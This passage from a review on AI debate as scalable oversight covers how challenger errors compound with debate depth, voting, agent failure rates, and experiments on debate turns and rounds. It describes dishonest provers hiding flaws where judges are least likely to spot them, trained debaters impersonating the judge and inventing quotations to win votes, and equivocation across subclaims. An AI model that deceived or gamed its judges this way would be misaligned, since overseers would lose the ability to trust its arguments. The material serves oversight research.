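ε<sup>v</sup> / (ε<sup>v</sup> + (1 − ε)<sup>v</sup>).

At ε = 0.1% and a lead of three, the chance of an error is about one in a billion per move, or one in a thousand for the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

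A challenger could use the same method in private before naming a subclaim. If it errs on 10% of splits and its attempts are independent, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to 0.14%. This raises its chance of getting through 64 levels without an error from 0.1% to 92%. Voting only at the end helps less. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over complete answers barely increased the number of steps a model could handle.

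The method depends on mistakes being independent, and in the Hanoi puzzle they mostly were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves still caused repeated trouble, and one took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced such cases by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong around 10% of the time.

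In other puzzles, models make the same mistake repeatedly. *LEAD* (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of checkers must swap places. Models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few "hard steps" in the larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time, the first answer to lead by three votes is right only 23% of the time. Different models tended to make different errors, so a vote among several models might work better.

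### Does the error rate stay constant?

The formula (1 − ε)<sup>d</sup> assumes that a mistake is equally likely at every level. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made the same assumption about AI agents working on software and research tasks, with minutes of task length in place of levels. The data came from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, where a task's length is the time a human would need for it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

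Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that take people 59 minutes. If its failure rate were constant over the length of a task, it would complete 80% of tasks that take people 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data, and suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can make the whole task fail.

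In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. New fits to METR's data suggested that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. In the typical fit for an AI agent, the failure rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. If debates worked like this, errors at the deeper levels would be less likely than the formula implies.

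However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in 2025. Suppose agents have a 10% chance of failing each hour on half of the tasks and a 50% chance on the rest. Each task's failure rate stays constant, but the overall rate falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because a growing share of the remaining tasks are easy.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a success curve of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the rate changes. Two runs of a one-hour task have some chance of both succeeding, and a single run of some longer task has the same chance. That longer task takes two hours if the failure rate is constant, more than two if the rate falls during the task (because the second hour is then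 safer than a fresh first hour), and less than two if it rises.

For the most capable models in METR's data, the matching task was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising rate. But in the newer of METR's two data releases, this result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. Runs that share the same mistakes could also produce it without a rising rate. The interpretation also depends on a long task being like a short one that goes on for longer. Still, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate, so a constant ε remains a reasonable starting assumption for modeling debate.

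### What depth would these rates allow?

The next table puts the measured rates into the depth formula. It treats each tested task as one choice by the challenger, and assumes independent errors and no voting.

| Task | Error rate | Depth with a 50% chance of success | Depth with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One addition, GPT-5 | 0.01% | about 6,800 | about 500 |
| One Hanoi move, GPT-4.1 mini | about 0.1% | about 690 | about 50 |
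| Tracking a problem's state after a correct step | 3.1% | 22 | 1 |
| First error in an olympiad proof, GPT-5.4 with Lean | 18.6% | 3 | 0 |
| First error in an olympiad proof, GPT-5.4 alone | 27.7% | 2 | 0 |
| Sound rejection of a flawed advanced proof, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.2% | 1 | 0 |

The upper rows are a fair guide for debates about ordinary computations, where the challenger can redo each part. At those rates, a debate can go well past the 20 levels needed for a million steps before its error exceeds the 5% target. In the lower rows, which are more relevant to arguments in words, a single level already exceeds that target.

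Each level in the lower rows narrows the search by more, though. If a proof has about eight steps, naming the wrong one narrows the search as much as three halvings, so three such levels cover 512 steps. The proof tests are also harder than a challenger's task in one respect, because the model has to decide whether there is an error, while a challenger who already knows that the claim is false only has to find it.

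### Nobody was hiding the flaws

The biggest gap in this evidence is that no opponent in these tests puts the flaw where it would be hardest to find. The mistakes in ProcessBench are accidental, and many come in the first few steps. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of solutions, mainly because the experts didn't agree on where the mistake was. A dishonest prover would have good reason to use the kind of flaw that experts disagree about.

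A small test suggests what kinds of flaws current models might miss. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes 21 difficult proofs, ten of them invalid. Current models found the errors in eight of the ten when they read each proof as a whole. The invalid proofs they missed made false mathematics look rigorous and plausible, on topics the models didn't know well.

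Such a prover could steer the debate toward hard steps like those in Checkers Jumping. A challenger that errs on 0.1% of splits has a 98% chance of getting through 20 levels without an error. If its error rate on just one of those splits is 60%, that chance falls to 39%.

The test-takers could also see the whole argument. In a recursive debate, the challenger has to decide whether to dispute a subclaim before the prover has written the support for it. To measure ε under realistic conditions, researchers would need to train a prover to hide flaws, show the challenger only the subclaims at each split, and record how often the challenger picks a false one.

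## Do longer and deeper debates give better verdicts?

Researchers use "more debate" to mean three different things. Two opponents can take more *turns* arguing about the same claim in front of a judge. They can go down more *levels* of subclaims, as in recursive debate. Or several models with a common goal can hold more *rounds* of discussion before they vote. Only extra levels directly test how errors grow with depth. The formula (1 − ε)<sup>d</sup> describes a series of choices that each narrow the dispute, and an extra turn or round may not narrow it.

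### Few experiments change the depth

Ought, a research organization that studied how to break reasoning into small tasks, had people evaluate arguments laid out as trees of claims (Ought, 2020). At depth 0, they distinguished true top claims from false ones no better than chance. They did better with trees one or two levels deep, across a range of settings. Breaking an argument into steps can therefore help people judge it, but two levels are too few to show errors adding up, because with a 1% error rate at each level, the second level would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point.

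*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes AI agents that look for limitations a scientific paper fails to mention, splitting broad concerns into narrower ones. Adding a second level of splitting raised the share of known limitations they found from 36.1% to 37.4%. But the share of their suggestions that matched a known limitation fell from 40.3% to 22.1%, because the agents tended to split concerns that were already specific into narrow, overlapping pieces. This is a drawback of greater depth, but the experiment doesn't measure how often a debater follows the wrong branch.

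Guan and Hou did use recursive debate in their prover-estimator experiment, but they kept the trees shallow to save computing time and did not compare accuracy at different depths. None of these three experiments shows how the accuracy of a full recursive debate changes with depth.

### More turns in front of a judge

There is more evidence about turns. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, each turn showed the judge one more pixel. The honest side won more often with six pixels than with four, whether or not the liar had to commit to an answer. However, each pixel was a true fact about the image, whereas an extra turn in a debate in words may add nothing true.

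Later studies moved to reading comprehension, mostly using long passages from the QuALITY dataset. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to a review by Kenton and colleagues. The studies that followed had better results, but for reasons other than length. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker models judge, especially when the debaters were more persuasive.

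A 2024 study, also led by Kenton, included tasks where the debaters had no such advantage. On these tasks, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge the question directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In these studies, the debaters' knowledge and skill at arguing seem to have mattered more than the length of the debate.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) directly compares debates of two and four turns, measuring how much better a debater scores when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. This advantage was no greater in the longer debates, whether the debaters spoke in sequence or at the same time. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the paper calls for testing this finding on more complex questions.

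*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In it, people evaluate an answer, then a critique of the answer, then a critique of the critique. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small AI model answered 46.1% correctly. People who worked from its answers were right 53.1% of the time at the critique stage and 56.3% at the critique-of-critique stage. This recursion adds layers of comment on one answer, so it is more like adding turns to a debate than splitting a claim.

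Debates of the same length can also help one judge and hurt another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates about unfamiliar technologies, with three turns per debater and at most 100 words per turn. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

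### One, two and three turns in training

All of these studies used debaters with fixed abilities. Kenton and colleagues trained theirs, which allowed them to see how extra turns affect a judge whom the debaters are learning to exploit. They compared three formats:

1. Alice solves a mathematics problem and the judge rules on the solution.
2. Bob adds a critique before the ruling.
3. Alice also replies to Bob's critique.

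A single model, in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. It voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The rewards did not depend on the true answers, so the researchers could use those answers to check whether the judge was still telling right solutions from wrong ones.

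The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one. When Alice trained alone, she learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Adding the critique raised the best accuracy by about two percentage points, which closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training on the true answers.

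The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone.

| Format | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Reliability falls steadily | Least reliable of the three |
| Solution and critique | Reliability lasts much longer | Better, but much less robust than the standard judge |
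| Solution, critique and reply | No advantage over a critique alone | Most reliable of the three |

Final accuracy with the weakened judge followed the same order. With all three turns, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was with two. So an extra turn can partly make up for a weak judge, but it adds little when the judge is reliable. The comparison with the standard judge comes only from preliminary runs.

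The debaters' behaviour was less encouraging than the accuracy. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw her reply. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a "tentative positive update" on the value of extra turns.

These results provide little evidence about depth, because Alice and Bob argue about the whole solution throughout. The judge also has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a judge who sees a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong. In a recursive debate, the judge would only have to check the disputed step.

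### Three rounds, then a slight decline

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each round separately. Their system decides whether a chatbot's reply to a malicious request is harmful. A critic argues that the reply is unsafe, a defender disputes this, and a judge gives the verdict. The same small model, Qwen3-14B, plays all three roles. The table shows how well the verdicts agreed with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

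| Maximum rounds | Agreement with people | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $0.12 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $0.29 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $0.36 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $0.44 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $0.47 |

The first round accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain. After three rounds, the small model comes close to GPT-4o judging alone, which scores 0.759. Agreement then falls by 0.011 over the next two rounds, which Lin and colleagues attribute to noise and accumulated errors.

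Accumulated error is only one possible explanation. The system stops a debate early if the two sides agree on the risk level or start repeating themselves. The fourth and fifth rounds add little to the cost, which suggests that few debates get that far. Those that do are probably the borderline cases, where human labels are least certain and another exchange can change the verdict in either direction.

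### Discussion among cooperating models

In most work called "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and vote. There are no opposing sides. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on 13 datasets with nine models. In one standard method, three copies of a model discuss a question for two rounds. The figures below are averages over the five models tested on the benchmark's seven text datasets.

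| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 60.2% |
| Majority vote of five separate answers | 61.6% |
| Three models, two rounds of discussion | 62.2% |
| Two models assigned to opposite sides, three rounds | 52.9% |

Voting without discussion gives about two-thirds of the improvement. For all five models, the method that assigns opposite sides did worse than a direct answer, so making models disagree does not by itself improve their answers.

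Adding rounds did not help much either. On competition mathematics, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly after the first rounds. On mathematics questions with images, another small model's accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. Increasing the number of models from two to six helped more, raising accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on competition mathematics and from 66.6% to 70.2% on the image questions. With 500 questions per dataset, some of these differences could be due to chance.

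The decline is clearer in *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where models decide whether a statement follows from articles of Japan's Civil Code. Qwen3-8B's accuracy tended to fall as the limit on discussion rose from one round to five, though the size of the decline is uncertain because the three test sets contain only 264 questions in total. Adding more models raised accuracy modestly. Three copies of Qwen3-8B that discussed each question and then voted were still right 89.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a direct answer. But the same method lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.9% to 68.5%.

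A transcript from Nguyen and colleagues shows how a longer discussion can go wrong. Three models judged whether it followed from the law that a creditor who holds a property as security pays its management costs "unless the contract provides otherwise". In the first round, all three correctly said that it did. In the second, one objected that the article of law did not contain the exception, the other two accepted the objection, and the group gave the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend ending a discussion as soon as everyone agrees.

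### Why these declines may not be compounding errors

In a recursive debate, a challenger who takes the wrong branch can't return to the original claim. In a discussion, the original question stays in view, so the group can correct a mistake in the next round or abandon a right answer. Suppose each round has a probability u of spoiling a right group answer and a probability r of repairing a wrong one. If u and r stay the same from round to round, the share of right answers moves towards

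r / (u + r).

With illustrative values of u = 5% and r = 25%, a group that starts at 80% accuracy rises to 83% and stays there. If u is 10% instead, its accuracy falls to 71% and levels off. Repeated revision should therefore lead to a plateau, which can be higher or lower than the starting point. In a recursive debate where both sides make mistakes, however, more levels bring true and false claims closer to the same chance of passing, until the verdict no longer indicates whether a claim is true.

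Constant values of u and r can't produce the rise followed by a fall seen in the safety evaluations. That pattern requires repairs to become rarer or spoiled answers to become more common as the discussion continues. This could easily happen if the first rounds correct the easy mistakes and leave only those that all the models share.

Several findings suggest that conformity is an important cause. In a manual review of 100 failed discussions, *M3MAD-Bench* found that the models had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions in 65 of them. In another 17, a right answer came up but was not selected in the end. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that in panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong, even though the judges who were right had been more confident.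 In panels of dissimilar judges, the pattern reversed.

Speaking order also affects accuracy, which a fixed error rate per step would not explain. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong model in a group with two weaker ones and had them speak in turn for four rounds. In a pilot study, accuracy had largely levelled off by that point. Across ten combinations of models, the group was less accurate when the strong model spoke last than when it spoke first. Instructing the strong model to be less agreeable recovered some of the lost accuracy. The models, questions and number of steps were the same in both orders, so the difference must come from how the models influenced one another.

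Conformity matters less when something outside the discussion can show that an answer is wrong. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026), teams of models turn business problems into mathematical ones and run them through a solver. They debate until the solver gives matching results or they reach a limit on rounds. These teams sometimes found a correct formulation even when every initial attempt was flawed, which they could not have done just by copying one another.

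Models in a discussion do pass on some errors, though. In another of the legal transcripts, the first model misread an exception in the law and the others built on its reading. This looks much like a false subclaim that a later step inherits. Final accuracy doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from an inherited mistake like this or from conformity.

### An experiment that would test compounding

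The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. It uses a program with 4,096 steps, so 12 halvings narrow the dispute to a single step. A dishonest prover claims a wrong result, and its account of the program's run contains one false step. The researchers can run the program themselves, so they know whether each possible subclaim is true.

The computer also acts as the judge, which makes it possible to change the depth and nothing else. It can check a block of any size, so the debate can stop after three, six, nine or 12 levels, with 512, 64, eight or one step left to check. The original question, the debaters and the reliability of the judge stay the same. If the challenger errs on 2% of splits at every level, the results should look like this:

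| Levels before the judge rules | Steps left to check | False claims defeated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 94% |
| 6 | 64 | 89% |
| 9 | 8 | 83% |
| 12 | 1 | 78% |

With 400 debates at each depth, the random error in these percentages would be about one or two points, small enough to see the trend. The curve will flatten out if mistakes happen mostly near the top, and fall faster if smaller claims are harder to debate.

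The researchers would also log, at each level, whether the current claim is true, which of its subclaims are true, whether they support it, and which one the challenger picked. The overall success rate always equals the product of the success rates at each level, measured among the debates still on the false path, so checking that they match tests nothing. A better test is to show the same splits to fresh copies of the challenger that haven't seen the debate. If they make mistakes at the same rate, deep debates fail because they give the challenger more chances to err. If the challenger does worse inside the debate, something about the debate is adding errors, such as its length or the prover's persuasion.

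Repeating each debate would show whether the challenger fails at random or always at the same splits. Comparing it with a version that has the same amount of text but doesn't narrow the dispute would separate the effect of depth from the effect of reading a longer transcript.

In the next stage, a weak model would replace the computer as judge. Stopping early would then leave the judge a harder task, while going deeper would give the challenger more chances to make a mistake. The depth with the best verdicts would show where these two effects balance for that judge and challenger.

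Moving from programs to arguments in words is harder, because nobody can compute the truth of every subclaim. Guan and Hou suggest starting with final claims that a program can check, such as the claim that a passage contains certain evidence, and limiting subclaims to a few fixed types. Before training, they would also measure whether each subclaim is relevant to the claim above it. They would leave deep trees with deliberately hidden flaws until last.

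*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes using trial debates as evidence that the recursive structure leads to true answers. It also warns that a debater could give the same term different meanings in different subclaims, such as "between 5 and 10" in a claim about primes. A judge who sees only the last claim would miss this, so people would have to check the log for how claims were split into subclaims, as well as checking the verdicts.
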